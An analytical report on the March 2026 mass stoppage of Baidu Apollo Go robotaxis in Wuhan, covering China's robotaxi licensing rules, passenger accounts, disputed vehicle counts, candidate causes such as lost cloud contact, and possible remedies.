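# The Baidu Apollo Go robotaxi outage in Wuhan and China's freeze on new robotaxi licenses

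## How a driverless taxi service works and how China licenses it

Apollo Go is the driverless taxi service of Baidu, the Chinese technology company best known for its search engine. Its cars, called robotaxis, drive themselves and carry paying passengers, usually with nobody in the driver's seat. On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of them stopped in traffic in Wuhan, a city of 14 million people in central China, some with passengers inside. Hu, writing for the business site Bamboo Works, cites a Reuters count of at least 100 cars, along with foreign press reports that China then stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses. Understanding both events requires knowing how much of the driving depends on computers and staff outside the car, and what a Chinese license allows an operator to do.

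### Level 4 and its limits

China's national standard GB/T 40429-2021 sorts driving automation into six levels. (GB/T marks a recommended standard and GB a mandatory one.) Yu, Zhu and Zheng's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* lists them as emergency assistance (Level 0), driver assistance (1), partial automation (2), conditional automation (3), high automation (4) and full automation (5). Up to Level 2, a person drives and the system helps. Robotaxis are Level 4, which Hu describes as the lowest fully autonomous level.

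Levels 3 and 4 differ in what happens when the system reaches its limits. The Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's draft rules for 2026, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则*, define both. At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions, but a human driver must take over when the system issues a takeover request. At Level 4, the system may still issue a request, but the people in the car can ignore it. The car must therefore be able to reach safety without their help, so an operator can leave the driver's seat empty.

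Engineers call the external limits the operational design domain. A Level 5 car would have no such limits. In the Xiamen draft, the limits cover the road's edges and surface, traffic infrastructure, temporary road changes, other road users, the natural environment, and support from communications networks and digital maps. If an operator has made a working data connection one of the conditions, a car that loses the connection is outside its limits, even if its cameras and brakes work.

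### One ride, from booking to drop-off

A passenger books a ride through a phone app. The request goes to the operator's cloud platform, the central computers that dispatch the cars, monitor them and connect them to staff. The platform assigns an available car and sends it the pick-up point and destination.

A Bloomberg reporter rode in one of Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan in July 2024 and described the trip in Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). A transparent divider closed off the empty driver's seat, and the steering wheel turned by itself. The car mostly moved at around 20 km/h and once reached 50 km/h. Baidu was discounting fares heavily at the time and took almost 26 yuan off a half-hour trip of almost ten kilometers, which left a fare of about 14 yuan ($1.93). The app restricted bookings in at least two parts of the city.

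A computer in the car does the driving. It locates the car by combining sensor readings with a detailed map, tracks nearby vehicles and people, predicts where they will go, chooses a path, and controls the steering, motor and brakes. It repeats these steps many times a second, too often to wait for responses from a distant data center.

Cars also receive information from further away over the mobile network. Asia Business Daily's *Starting with 5, Now 400 Fully Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, a Korean report from Wuhan, describes traffic lights and roadside sensors that detect obstacles and alert cars within ten seconds. At 50 km/h a car covers almost 140 meters in ten seconds, so a warning that late may help it choose a route or lane but is no use for braking.

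The car also sends data to the platform. The Xiamen draft requires each car to report its identity, control mode, position and motion in real time, at least once a second. Each car must also keep a fuller record of at least the 90 seconds before any accident or failure, including camera footage, faults and any remote commands it received. These records should show whether a car stopped because of a fault on board or something from outside.

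The platform also lets employees help the cars remotely. In remote assistance, an employee gives the car advice or permission, for example to pass a badly parked truck, but the car still drives itself, so a short network delay does little harm. Remote driving, where the employee steers and brakes over the network, tolerates much less delay. Chinese local rules require remote safety officers, who each watch one or more driverless cars, and several cities expect these officers to be able to take over the driving.

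The number of cars one officer may watch varies by city. Jiangmen, in the southern province of Guangdong, has required at least one officer for every three cars since September 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide whose compiler used language models and warns that it is not authoritative. This ratio works as long as the cars need help at different times, but if all three need it at once, two have to wait.

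In Wuhan, remote staff replaced the safety supervisors who used to sit in the driver's seat. Ren Xuefeng, vice president of a company that supplies smart-road technology there, told Asia Business Daily that the supervisors left the cars as 5G connections became faster and cloud-based support became possible. The change saved one employee's wages per car. It also made the network, previously used mainly to send out bookings, part of the safety arrangements.

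At the destination the software selects a place to stop, the passenger gets out, and the platform assigns the next trip.

### When a car cannot finish the trip

An automated car's software starts a minimal risk maneuver when the car cannot continue its trip, for example because a sensor has failed, the road has flooded, or the car is outside its operating limits. The maneuver ends in a stable, stopped state called the minimal risk condition. The risk is minimal only compared with driving on in a faulty state, so a car stopped in the fast lane of an expressway can meet the definition.

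Pulling onto a shoulder or into a parking bay is the safest option for passengers and keeps the lanes clear, but it is also the hardest for a car that may be faulty. The car has to find a free space with its sensors and may have to cross several lanes to reach it. A bridge or an elevated expressway may have no shoulder.

A car that changes lanes and stops, normally in the slowest lane, doesn't need free space beside the road. But it has to merge into a gap, perhaps with impaired sensors, so it could hit a vehicle alongside, and it still blocks a lane once it stops.

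A robotaxi needs little more than working brakes to stop in its lane, so it can still do this when almost everything else has failed. The main danger is that drivers behind it, who expect moving traffic, may hit the stationary car. The queue can also hold up ambulances. On a fast road, passengers have to either stay in a car that may be hit or get out among moving cars.

A remote employee may be able to get a stopped car moving again by clearing it to drive on or by taking control of it. Otherwise, a crew has to travel to the car. Beijing's regulation on autonomous vehicles, in force since April 1, 2025, relies on human intervention. Under Article 33, published in the Beijing Municipal People's Congress' *北京市人民代表大会常务委员会公告* (2024), when a car breaks down or leaves its permitted roads, the driver or safety officer must reduce the danger through steps such as taking manual control, switching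 on the hazard lights, slowing down, and parking where the car does not obstruct traffic. If nobody is on board, the safety officer can do these things only over the network. The article does not cover a car that the officer cannot reach over the network. Shanghai wrote rules for stopped driverless cars in October 2026.

### City permits, with Beijing as the example

Chinese robotaxis have run under pilot permits, which cities issue to let specific vehicles test, carry passengers or charge fares on listed roads. A pilot permit differs from type approval, the official approval a vehicle model needs before anyone may make and sell it. China had no national law on automated driving when the Wuhan cars stopped, and its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems came later, in July 2026.

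Meanwhile, more than 50 cities had written their own rules by January 2025, starting with Shenzhen in 2022, according to An's *Over 50 Chinese Cities Issue Self-Driving, Intelligent Connected Vehicle Rules*. Wuhan's regulation took effect in March 2025, according to Zhai's *Policy Cooling Period Ends as Robotaxis Set for Public Testing* (2025). Xiamen and other cities base their procedures on the central ministries' 2021 trial rules for road tests and demonstrations, and add a stage for commercial operation.

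Yu and colleagues defend this order of events, arguing that national legislation would be premature, that local rules let the authorities gather experience, and that competition between cities helps the industry grow. Baidu and the technology company Huawei funded part of their research. The argument about experience seems sound, but competition between cities can also encourage lenient regulation. Wuhan became Baidu's largest proving ground partly because its authorities were more relaxed than others, according to the Bloomberg report in Fortune.

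Beijing's regulation sets out the usual path clearly:

1. A company that wants to test its cars on public roads applies to the city's economy and information technology bureau. The bureau organizes a review and fixes the roads and areas, and the traffic police issue temporary plates.
2. A company that has completed its road tests and meets the conditions can apply for demonstrations, in which the cars carry people or goods on a trial basis.
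3. After the demonstrations the company can ask for a safety assessment, by a panel of experts or a recognized testing body. Cars that pass can get special plates for automated vehicles.
4. The company then applies to the transport department for an operating pilot, the stage for running an actual taxi service. It has to submit a plan with the area, routes, number of cars and emergency measures, and to show that it can cover its liabilities.

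Under Article 17, the municipal government decides which roads and areas are open to automated cars. Under Article 23, the transport department and other agencies set the total number of vehicles for each use. An operator therefore needs new approval from officials to add cars or districts, and a halt to new permits can stop expansion without removing cars already on the road.

An operator in the pilot stage must also have a platform that monitors its cars, staff and network in real time, and must write emergency plans and hold drills. The fines are small for a company of Baidu's size. An operator that runs a pilot without permission pays 30,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $4,300 to $14,300) and forfeits the illegal earnings. One that fails to provide qualified safety officers, and refuses to correct this, pays 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. Losing the permit would matter more to Baidu, and the city can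 end a pilot if neglected maintenance has serious consequences.

Beijing's regulation leaves the test distances to other documents, but rules elsewhere give an idea of them. The Xiamen draft, which assumes a driver in the car, requires 240 hours or 1,000 kilometers of automated driving on the intended roads before a car may carry passengers, with no traffic violations and no accident for which the car was responsible. At the 20 km/h that the Bloomberg reporter found typical in Wuhan, 1,000 kilometers takes 50 hours. Jiangmen's rules of September 2026 require more before a company may charge fares: 200,000 kilometers of road tests, 100,000 kilometers of demonstrations and 10,000 passengers. Meeting these requirements provides some evidence of how well the cars drive, but very little about what a fleet does when all its cars lose the same service at once, because a company can meet every requirement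 without that ever happening.

Taking the person out of the car is a further step. In Wuxi, near Shanghai, *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则* divides each stage into a mode with a driver and a mode without one, and companies must move up level by level. Fewer companies reach the later stages. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026), the city licensed 932 vehicles from 41 companies in 2025, but only 192 of them, from 13 companies, were licensed for demonstration operation.

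The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates vehicle products, launched a separate national pilot program with three other ministries in 2023. Under MIIT's *智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点实施指南（试行）*, manufacturers seek approval for an automated model and then run it within limited areas of a city. The ministries had selected nine companies by June 2024, according to Yu and colleagues.

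### Apollo Go's size before the outage

Baidu (2026) reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, an average of about 260,000 a week, with a weekly peak above 300,000. Total rides had more than tripled in a year. By February 2026 the service had provided over 20 million rides and had a "global footprint" of 26 cities. That footprint includes foreign markets, in some of which Baidu was still only testing. All these figures come from the company's unaudited internal records.

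Wuhan had given the service an unusually large area to work in. The city had about 3,379 kilometers of open test roads across 12 districts at the end of 2023, according to the Hubei Daily article *武汉加速跃向全球“自动驾驶”第一城* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2024). Apollo Go already ran on the airport expressway, and in February 2024 its driverless cars began crossing the Yangtze bridges.

The number of cars in Wuhan is less certain. Huang and colleagues counted nearly 570 self-driving vehicles in regular use at the end of March 2024, but that included buses and other operators' cars. On August 1, 2024, Bloomberg reported more than 500 Apollo Go cars and plans for another 1,000 by the end of the year. Business Standard's *Beijing to boost driverless vehicle use*, published in the last days of 2024, still gives 1,000 cars as a target. Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*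 (2026) gives over 1,000 "as of late 2024", but only in an AI-generated digest beside the article.

Asia Business Daily gave a figure of just 400 in an autumn 2025 report. The figure is probably out of date, since the same passage describes May 2022 as "just two years ago", which suggests the count is from 2024.

The fleet therefore most plausibly had about 1,000 cars by the start of 2025, and it may well have grown over the next 15 months, since the number of rides rose quickly. If it still had about 1,000 cars on March 31, 2026, the stopped cars, at least 100 by the Reuters count, were about a tenth of the fleet or more.

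## Wuhan, March 31, 2026: what happened to the cars and passengers

The first robotaxis probably stopped at least ten minutes before the Wuhan police heard about them. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* includes accounts of two passengers. A woman surnamed Zhou got into an Apollo Go car at around 8:30 p.m., and it stopped on an elevated road a little over ten minutes later. A man surnamed Lu said at about 10:40 p.m. that he had been stuck for nearly two hours, so his car must have stopped at about 8:45 or soon after. Both stopping times are approximate, but they are consistent with each other.

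### From the first calls to the police statement

The traffic police began receiving reports from the public at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin. *System malfunction leaves robotaxis stranded in traffic* (Information Age, 2026) quotes the police as saying that calls then came in "one after another". Police officers and transport officials went out to the cars with Apollo Go staff.

Many of the cars had stopped on the Second and Third Ring Roads and other main roads, according to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese article published a hundred days after the outage. Ring roads of this kind are elevated and have no traffic lights, so traffic on them moves fast. TechNode, citing witnesses and passengers, reported that some cars stood in the fast lane or in the middle of an elevated road with their hazard lights flashing. At least one car stopped just after turning a corner, presumably on an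 ordinary street.

Whatever the cause, the cars performed the simplest minimal risk maneuver, which is to stop in the lane. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside.

Clearing the roads took hours because the crews had to go from car to car, get the passengers out and tow the vehicles away. Lu left the Third Ring Road around 11 p.m. According to TechNode, all the passengers were out by the early hours of April 1, and traffic gradually returned to normal.

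Early that morning, the city police's Traffic Management Bureau posted a short statement on the social network Weibo. The police said multiple Apollo Go cars had stopped in the middle of the road and could not move, and that the likely cause was a system malfunction. They did not specify which system. They also said that the passengers had got out safely, nobody was hurt and the investigation was continuing.

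Baidu published nothing that night. An Apollo Go customer service employee told City News Service that they knew of no widespread malfunction and could look into a case only if given the vehicle's number. As of April 3, the company still had not formally responded in public, according to *System glitch halts Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan* (Cheng, 2026).

### How many cars stopped

The police did not publish a count of the affected cars. Bloomberg, in a report based on the Weibo statement and carried by Insurance Journal, called the number unclear. The most widely repeated figure, at least 100, comes from a traffic police officer who spoke in a video by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. Reuters reported that figure on April 1 in an article that The Express Tribune published as *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

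An officer at the scene also put the number of affected robotaxis at around 100, according to fnnews' *Over 100 Baidu Robotaxis Break Down in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers on Roads* (2026), a Korean report that draws on the Chinese outlet Fengmian News. An Associated Press story in Courthouse News, *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan*, instead attributed "more than 100" to the police statement. Carscoops (2026), a car news site, gave the highest specific figure, around 200, about a month after the outage.

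| Number of cars | Where the figure comes from | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 80 to 100 | No origin given | ifeng, July 9 |
| Around 100 | Police officer at the scene, speaking of "our jurisdiction" | fnnews, April 1 |
| At least 100 | Traffic police officer in a video by The Paper | The Express Tribune, April 1 |
| More than 100 | Attributed to the police statement, probably by mistake | Courthouse News |
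| Around 200 | No clear origin given | Carscoops, about a month later |

"At least 100" is the best supported of these figures because it comes from someone who took part in the response and spoke within hours. But the two quotations from officers may well come from the same person, which would make them a single piece of evidence.

The higher figure of 200 is possible if "our jurisdiction" meant one police district and not the whole city, because more cars would then have stopped elsewhere. But nobody seems to have published the basis for that number. *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis* (McDee, 2026) attributes "as many as 200" only to "some reports". Information Age writes of "hundreds" of robotaxis, also without support.

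The share of the fleet that stopped is even less certain. The German technology site heise, in *System failure at Baidu stops robotaxis on the street in Wuhan*, puts the Wuhan fleet at over 1,000 cars. The Associated Press gives "hundreds" for Wuhan and more than 1,000 for Baidu as a whole. If Wuhan had only 500 cars, the share would be a fifth instead of a tenth. Some of the fleet would have been parked or charging, so neither share shows whether the fault hit every car on the road that evening or only some.

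### What the passengers went through

The easiest reported escape took perhaps 15 minutes. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes at length the account the passenger gave to the Chinese outlet Red Star News. The car drove jerkily from the start but followed the right route. After turning a corner, it stopped and did not move again. The screen displayed a message that the driving system had a fault, that staff would arrive in about five minutes, and that the passenger should stay inside with the seat belt fastened.

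After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button on the ceiling. An employee answered within about ten to twenty seconds, asked about the trip, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The employee also said the passenger could get out. The door button worked, and the passenger walked away.

That evening, Zhou's car repeatedly warned her of a problem and advised her not to open the door. Once it had stopped on the elevated road, she was afraid to get out anyway. She called the emergency contact in the car and the customer service number in the app, but it took a long time for anyone to answer. They promised to send a specialist, but an hour and a half later nobody had come. Passing traffic police got her out.

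Lu was on the Third Ring Road, with large trucks passing on both sides. He filmed himself calling the number on the rear-seat screen, and the video shows the system repeatedly hanging up on him. He finally got through on a separate hotline, where an employee promised him a specialist too. He waited for nearly an hour, then called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at around 11 p.m. and escorted him off the elevated road.

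Two other reports describe a very similar passenger. Bloomberg interviewed "Luka", a 26-year-old livestreamer who did not want to give his full name. His car stopped on an expressway about 15 minutes into the trip. He called customer service more than a dozen times over 30 minutes before he got through, and was asked to stay in the car. After another hour he turned to the police, and they found somebody to drive the car out of danger.

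Wang interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose car also stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. His trip should have taken 20 minutes but took nearly two hours. The app kept showing the trip as active. About half an hour after the car stopped, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause.

These may all be the same man. The main difference is that City News Service's Lu called the SOS system useless, whereas Lu Guanggu told Wang that it eventually responded and that the car left the main carriageway only after that. One person could have said both about a long evening, but they could also be two people. Counting the reports as three independent witnesses would be a mistake.

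If Luka's account is right, a person could still drive at least one car, so its motor, steering and brakes had not failed.

Information Age quotes another rider, who posted on the Chinese social network Rednote after spending more than 90 minutes on an overpass among dump trucks. The rider started calling customer service at 9 p.m. but could not get through at first. Later, each employee who answered said a specialist was on the way. Some time after 10:30 p.m., the ride was canceled with the rider still in the car. The rider eventually got out with help and complained of "useless platitudes" from customer service.

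The SOS button and the phone lines worked for some people and not for others. The Red Star News passenger got an answer in seconds. A person quoted by fnnews, who was traveling with their family, pressed the emergency button on an elevated road and got no response. An unnamed passenger in ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service. This pattern looks more like far too few employees for the number of callers than a dead line, although a faulty connection in some of the cars would also fit.

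Faster answers would not have helped most of these people much, because they needed a person at the car. Zhou, Lu and the Rednote rider all eventually reached an employee and were promised that somebody would come. But Apollo Go would have needed crews for a hundred or more places at once, and those crews had to travel through the traffic jams that the cars were causing. The five minutes in the on-screen message may be realistic when one car breaks down near a depot. The police did much of the rescue work, including for Zhou, Lu and the family.

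Apollo Go also treated passengers very differently over money. It charged Zhou the full fare, and customer service did not mention compensation to her. It offered the Red Star News passenger a refund. It offered Lu Guanggu a free ride, another free trip and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each (about $2.90), but he did not think this made up for the lost time and distress. These accounts date from the first days after the outage, so Apollo Go may have paid Zhou and others something later.

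### Whether the doors opened

Some reports say passengers were locked in. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously And No One Really Knows* (Spooky, 2026), an article on the website Oddity Central, states that some people "simply couldn't open the car doors". If true, this would be a serious failure, because a passenger who is locked in cannot escape a fire or leave before a collision.

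Most of the evidence is against the claim that passengers were locked in. The officer in The Paper's video said the doors could be opened, but some passengers hesitated to get out because of the heavy traffic and called the police. The passenger in the Red Star News report opened a door and left. Lu Guanggu said his doors opened too, but he chose to stay inside. According to fnnews, the cars are designed so that passengers can unlock the doors with the emergency button. None of the passengers whose accounts appear above reported trying a door and finding it locked.

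Some coverage overstates what the police statement shows about whether passengers needed help getting out. In FintecDaily's version of the Chinese text, the police wrote only that passengers had got out safely and that nobody was hurt. heise took the statement to mean that passengers could get out without help, but it would also be true if officers had led them off an expressway. Cheng, writing for the state newspaper China Daily, reported that all passengers had received help getting out, which cannot be right if the Red Star News passenger simply walked away.

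There is no good evidence that the outage locked passengers in the cars, although nobody has published a check of all the cars, so a door may have jammed somewhere. The story about locked doors may have started with an officer's loose wording. Fnnews quotes the officer as saying that passengers "could not get out of the cars", but the same article explains that many of them thought it too dangerous to step into the traffic.

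Getting out of a stopped car on a ring road is dangerous. A passenger in the middle lane must cross at least one lane of traffic, at night, in front of drivers who do not expect anyone on foot. Crossing a 3.5-meter lane takes about two and a half seconds at a normal walking pace, and a truck at 80 km/h covers about 55 meters in that time. On an elevated road, the passenger then reaches a barrier with a drop behind it, and the nearest ramp may be a long walk away.

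Apollo Go told these passengers, on screen and through customer service, to stay in the car. This was probably the better choice for most of them, but it was still dangerous because other vehicles were hitting some of the cars.

### The collisions

Videos on Chinese social media showed vehicles rear-ending stopped robotaxis, according to Wang. The journalist Zeyi Yang posted one such video on X, and heise cites it as evidence that the situation was not entirely safe. TechNode and ifeng report multiple rear-end collisions, and ifeng says the drivers behind could not avoid the cars in time. The passenger with the family said drivers had to swerve abruptly around them.

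The police wrote that nobody was hurt and, as far as the reports show, did not mention collisions. Their statement is compatible with the account of collisions, because drivers who brake late and hit a stationary car at low speed may damage both vehicles without injuring anyone. Some of the robotaxis may also have been empty by then, or never have had a passenger.

The police statement came early, however, and people sometimes notice a neck injury only the next day. Carscoops still reported no injuries about a month later, which makes it more likely that the police were right. No report specifies how many collisions there were, how fast they were, or whether anyone was in the cars that were hit.

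The absence of injuries is weak evidence that stopping in the lane was safe. Heavy trucks passed close to both Lu and the Rednote rider, and a truck that hit either car at full speed could easily have killed the person inside.

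## Why more than a hundred cars stopped at once

Something made a hundred or more cars in Wuhan stop mid-trip at about the same time, and they stopped in moving traffic instead of pulling over. These are separate failures, because removing the trigger would not have kept the cars from stopping in the fast lane whenever something else went wrong. Even if the cars had pulled over properly, their passengers would still have been left without a ride.

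Neither Baidu nor the Wuhan authorities seem to have published a cause. On April 2, an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the bureau would publish its findings, according to FintecDaily. The investigation was still going on in late April, according to a Bloomberg report carried in The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*, and Baidu did not reply to a request for comment. In early September, FintecDaily wrote that Baidu had disclosed neither the cause nor what it had changed. Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (November 27, 2026) discusses the Wuhan service at length but gives no cause.

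Some Chinese articles state a cause as fact. In July, ifeng wrote that the cars had lost communication with the cloud platform, and in August it called the event a cloud system failure. Neither article names a source, so both may be repeating experts' guesses from the first days after the outage.

### One cause for many cars

In a common-mode failure, one cause disables many units at once because they all depend on the same thing. Robotaxis in one fleet usually run the same software and use the same map. Operators also run services such as routing, navigation and remote assistance on a central cloud, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026).

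Suppose a hypothetical fleet has 500 cars that run 20 hours a day, and each car has a 1 in 10,000 chance per hour of stopping because of a fault of its own. The fleet drives 3.65 million hours a year, so it has about 365 single stops, or one a day. A second fleet drives the same number of hours and its cars never stop individually, but one shared fault a year halts 365 of them together. Both fleets have the same number of stops per hour of driving, so a regulator who looked only at that figure could not tell them apart.

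The two fleets differ in how long their stopped cars block the road. Suppose each operator has ten crews, and a crew needs 30 minutes to clear a car. A car that stops alone is cleared in half an hour. If 100 cars stop together, the crews clear ten every half hour, so the average wait is two and three-quarter hours and the last car waits five. If all 365 stop together, the last one waits eighteen and a half hours. Over a year, the cars would block the road for a total of about 180 hours if they stopped one at a time and about 3,400 if they all stopped together. Traffic jams would make the real figures higher.

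The Wuhan cars almost certainly stopped for a shared reason. With the same numbers, the chance that 100 cars in the first fleet would stop independently within one hour is far below 1 in 10^100. The chance would still be negligible if the cars were a hundred times less reliable.

### Lost contact with the cloud platform

Zhu Xichan, the Tongji University professor, thinks the link between the cars and the cloud probably broke, triggering a safety mechanism that stopped all the cars in the affected area. In his account, the cars themselves had not broken down. His fullest explanation appears in Sina's *萝卜快跑“趴窝”三个月后，小鹏、吉利为何加速入场？* (2026), which quotes an interview he gave to Caiwen, an account on the messaging app WeChat.

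In a typical system of this kind, the car and the platform constantly exchange short messages. Mobile connections often drop out for a few seconds, for example in tunnels, so the car can't stop every time a message goes missing. Its software waits for a set period, and if nothing arrives, it treats the car as outside its operating limits and starts a minimal risk maneuver. When the platform itself stops sending messages, the waiting period runs out for all of its cars at nearly the same time.

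There is some direct evidence for this explanation, since customer service employees and the automated message in Lu Guanggu's car both gave the network as the cause. The employees' statements are weak evidence because the one who spoke to City News Service claimed not to know about the outage. The automated message is better evidence because it may reflect what the car's software detected. But the account of it comes from a single passenger, and an employee could have sent the message from the control center.

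It was known almost four years before the Wuhan outage that a lost connection could immobilize a fleet. In 2022, driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost contact with the company's servers at least four times within a few months in San Francisco, according to DeepLearning.AI's *When Self-Driving Cars Won't Drive*. The cars could not move for long periods, and on June 28 the fault affected nearly 60 cars.

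If the cars did lose contact, the fault was probably in Baidu's own systems rather than the public mobile network. Passengers on the ring roads used their phones to call customer service and the police, and one posted on social media. None of the accounts mentions a general phone outage. The mobile network could still have been at fault, because Baidu's cars may use a different carrier from the passengers, or capacity reserved for the cars.

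A good explanation also has to account for why the rest of the Wuhan fleet, perhaps nine cars out of ten, didn't stop. Zhu says the fault covered only part of the city. Sina's article names two bridges among the places where cars stopped, Taizihu and Baishazhou, both in the south of Wuhan. That fits a local fault, but Apollo Go may also just have had many cars in that area. Another possibility is that one group of servers failed and the cars connected to other groups kept driving.

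As far as the reports show, Zhu did not examine the cars. Wang reports that Zhu considered lost communication more likely than a failure of the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. This is a good argument against a hundred unrelated software faults, but a much weaker one against a single faulty update or wrong command, which would also stop many cars together.

### A safety self-check

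Industry insiders gave a different account to The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet. They said an unexpected situation had probably triggered the cars' safety self-check, and described the stop as "a proactive strategy by the system to ensure safety" (translated in EVMagz, 2026). The insiders are anonymous, and people in the industry have an interest in presenting the outage as a safety feature that worked.

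Their account may well be true, but it doesn't explain what made the self-check fail. A self-check is software that regularly tests whether the sensors, computers, map and connection are all in order. A lost connection is one possible cause of failure, and in that case the insiders and Zhu are describing the same event.

The self-check is an alternative explanation only if it raised a false alarm. This could happen on many cars at once if they all received the same bad input, such as a faulty software update or an error in the map. Apollo Go suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily. Expired digital certificates are another possible cause. Cars use them to prove their identity to the servers, and if a company issues a whole batch on one day, they all expire at once.

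The Red Star News passenger described a jerky ride and an on-screen fault message, which are weak evidence of a fault on board. However, the screen may show the same message for every kind of stop, and robotaxis can drive jerkily without any fault. TechNode cites analysts who say that either abnormal cloud communication or a flaw in the algorithms may have triggered the stop.

### A command to stop and collect data

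The explanation most damaging to Baidu has the least support. About a month after the outage, Carscoops cited an unnamed source as saying that Baidu engineers had ordered the cars to stop and collect data on the spot. Carscoops doesn't say who spoke to this source. Right after this claim, it credits the Japanese business magazine Nikkei Asia with a report about a meeting between ministries and robotaxi companies, so readers may assume that Nikkei reported both. But Carscoops doesn't attribute the claim to Nikkei, and no other outlet seems to have published it independently.

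The story is technically plausible. Cars produce far more sensor data than they can store, so they usually overwrite most of it quickly. Engineers who notice something strange may want a car to stop before it overwrites the relevant data. A stop order sent to only some of the cars would explain why those cars all behaved the same way and why most of the fleet was unaffected.

But a car can receive an order only if it has a connection, and with a working connection the engineers should have been able to cancel the order within minutes of seeing the first traffic jam. Some cars stood in the road for nearly two hours. The delay may have occurred because the software requires an employee to check each stopped car before it drives again, and a small team would need a long time to check a hundred. The claim also conflicts with the "network" explanation that customer service gave passengers, although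 the staff may not have known what the engineers had done.

Both stories could be partly right. The platform may have started to malfunction, and engineers may then have stopped the cars they could still reach in order to record the problem. Nobody has reported this version, but it would explain why one source blamed the network and another blamed the engineers.

Baidu's records could probably settle the matter quickly. An order sent to the whole group would make the cars begin braking within seconds of each other. After a lost connection, the stops would be somewhat more spread out, depending on when each car received its last message. An error in the map would stop each car only when it reached the faulty stretch. The passengers' accounts are too imprecise to distinguish these patterns, but cars and servers record times to a fraction of a second. Rules like those in the Xiamen draft also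 require cars to store any remote commands. A lack of data therefore probably doesn't explain why no finding has been published in eight months.

On the present evidence, the cars most likely stopped because they lost contact with Baidu's own platform. A false alarm after a faulty update is a serious alternative. The command story doesn't deserve much weight without a second source, but it is specific enough that Baidu could easily deny it if it were false.

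FintecDaily reports that in August Apollo Go added a risk notice to its booking app that lists network failures, interrupted communications, hacking and power failures. The notice is weak evidence about what happened in March, because a company's lawyers would list all of these risks whatever the cause. There is no public evidence of hacking.

### Why the cars stopped in their lanes

A Level 4 car should still be able to pull over without the platform, because it has its own sensors and computer and normally a stored map.

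The extra driving would not have taken long. A car at 60 km/h that brakes gently stops within about 70 meters, in roughly eight seconds. If it instead slows to 40 km/h, it can reach an exit one kilometer away in 90 seconds, or two kilometers away in three minutes. For a car with working sensors, three minutes of driving without supervision seems much less dangerous than two hours stopped on an expressway.

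At least one car, Lu Guanggu's, could leave the main carriageway once the SOS system had responded. It is unclear from his account whether the car drove itself after getting permission or an employee steered it remotely. If it drove itself, it may have been able to move the whole time and needed only a command, or a fault may have cleared while it was stopped.

Tech Brew notes that robotaxi systems are generally designed to pull over to a safe place and that the reason these cars didn't do so is unclear. Baidu has not explained its design, but there are several reasons why engineers might choose an immediate stop:

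- A car without a connection has no remote safety officer watching it, and an operator may worry that letting it drive on would violate the permit.
- The car doesn't know why the platform has gone silent. The operator might have been about to recall it because of a dangerous defect.
- Braking in the lane is simple, so engineers can test it much more thoroughly than a search for a parking space in heavy traffic.
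- If the self-check reports a fault in the sensors or the main computer, the software can no longer rely on them for a lane change.

The fourth reason is strong when it applies. The other three, which are about supervision, suspicion and convenience, get weaker as the road gets faster. On a street where traffic moves at 20 km/h, a robotaxi that stops in its lane is mostly a nuisance. Apollo Go later took its cars onto expressways and the Yangtze bridges, and it may have kept a rule that had worked well enough on slower streets.

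Sina's article defends the stop, arguing that the cars followed their safety logic and did not go out of control. That's true, and a driverless car that speeds on with a failed computer would be far worse. But the cars had other options. Zhu, whom the same article quotes, says they should have left the expressway, parked at the roadside, told the passengers to get out, and contacted the platform once everybody was in a safe area.

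A safe stop can be the right response for one car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens of cars make it together, according to an analysis by the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr that Kim's *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) summarizes in the Korean newspaper ETNews. The analysts whom TechNode cites suspect that the designers did not account for mass stops. Engineers who assess one car at a time will normally assume that help is on its way and that traffic can get around the car, but neither assumption holds when a hundred cars stop at once.

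### Which remedies would have helped

An unnamed senior analyst told Wang that operators need to reassess redundancy, meaning spare capacity that takes over after a failure, in the cars, the platform and the communication links. How much each remedy would have helped in Wuhan depends on the trigger:

| Remedy | Cars lose contact | Self-check raises a false alarm | Engineers send a stop command |
|---|---|---|---|
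| On-board fallback | Cars leave the lanes by themselves | Works if the car still trusts its sensors | Works if the car may choose where to stop |
| Staged commands and updates | Helps only if an update broke the connection | Limits the damage if an update caused the alarm | Limits the damage to the first few cars |
| Separate regional servers | Limits a server failure to one group of cars | Little help | Little help if the command goes to every group |
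| Backup links | Help if the mobile network failed, but not if the platform did | No help | No help |
| Spare rescue staff | Shorter waits | Shorter waits | Shorter waits |

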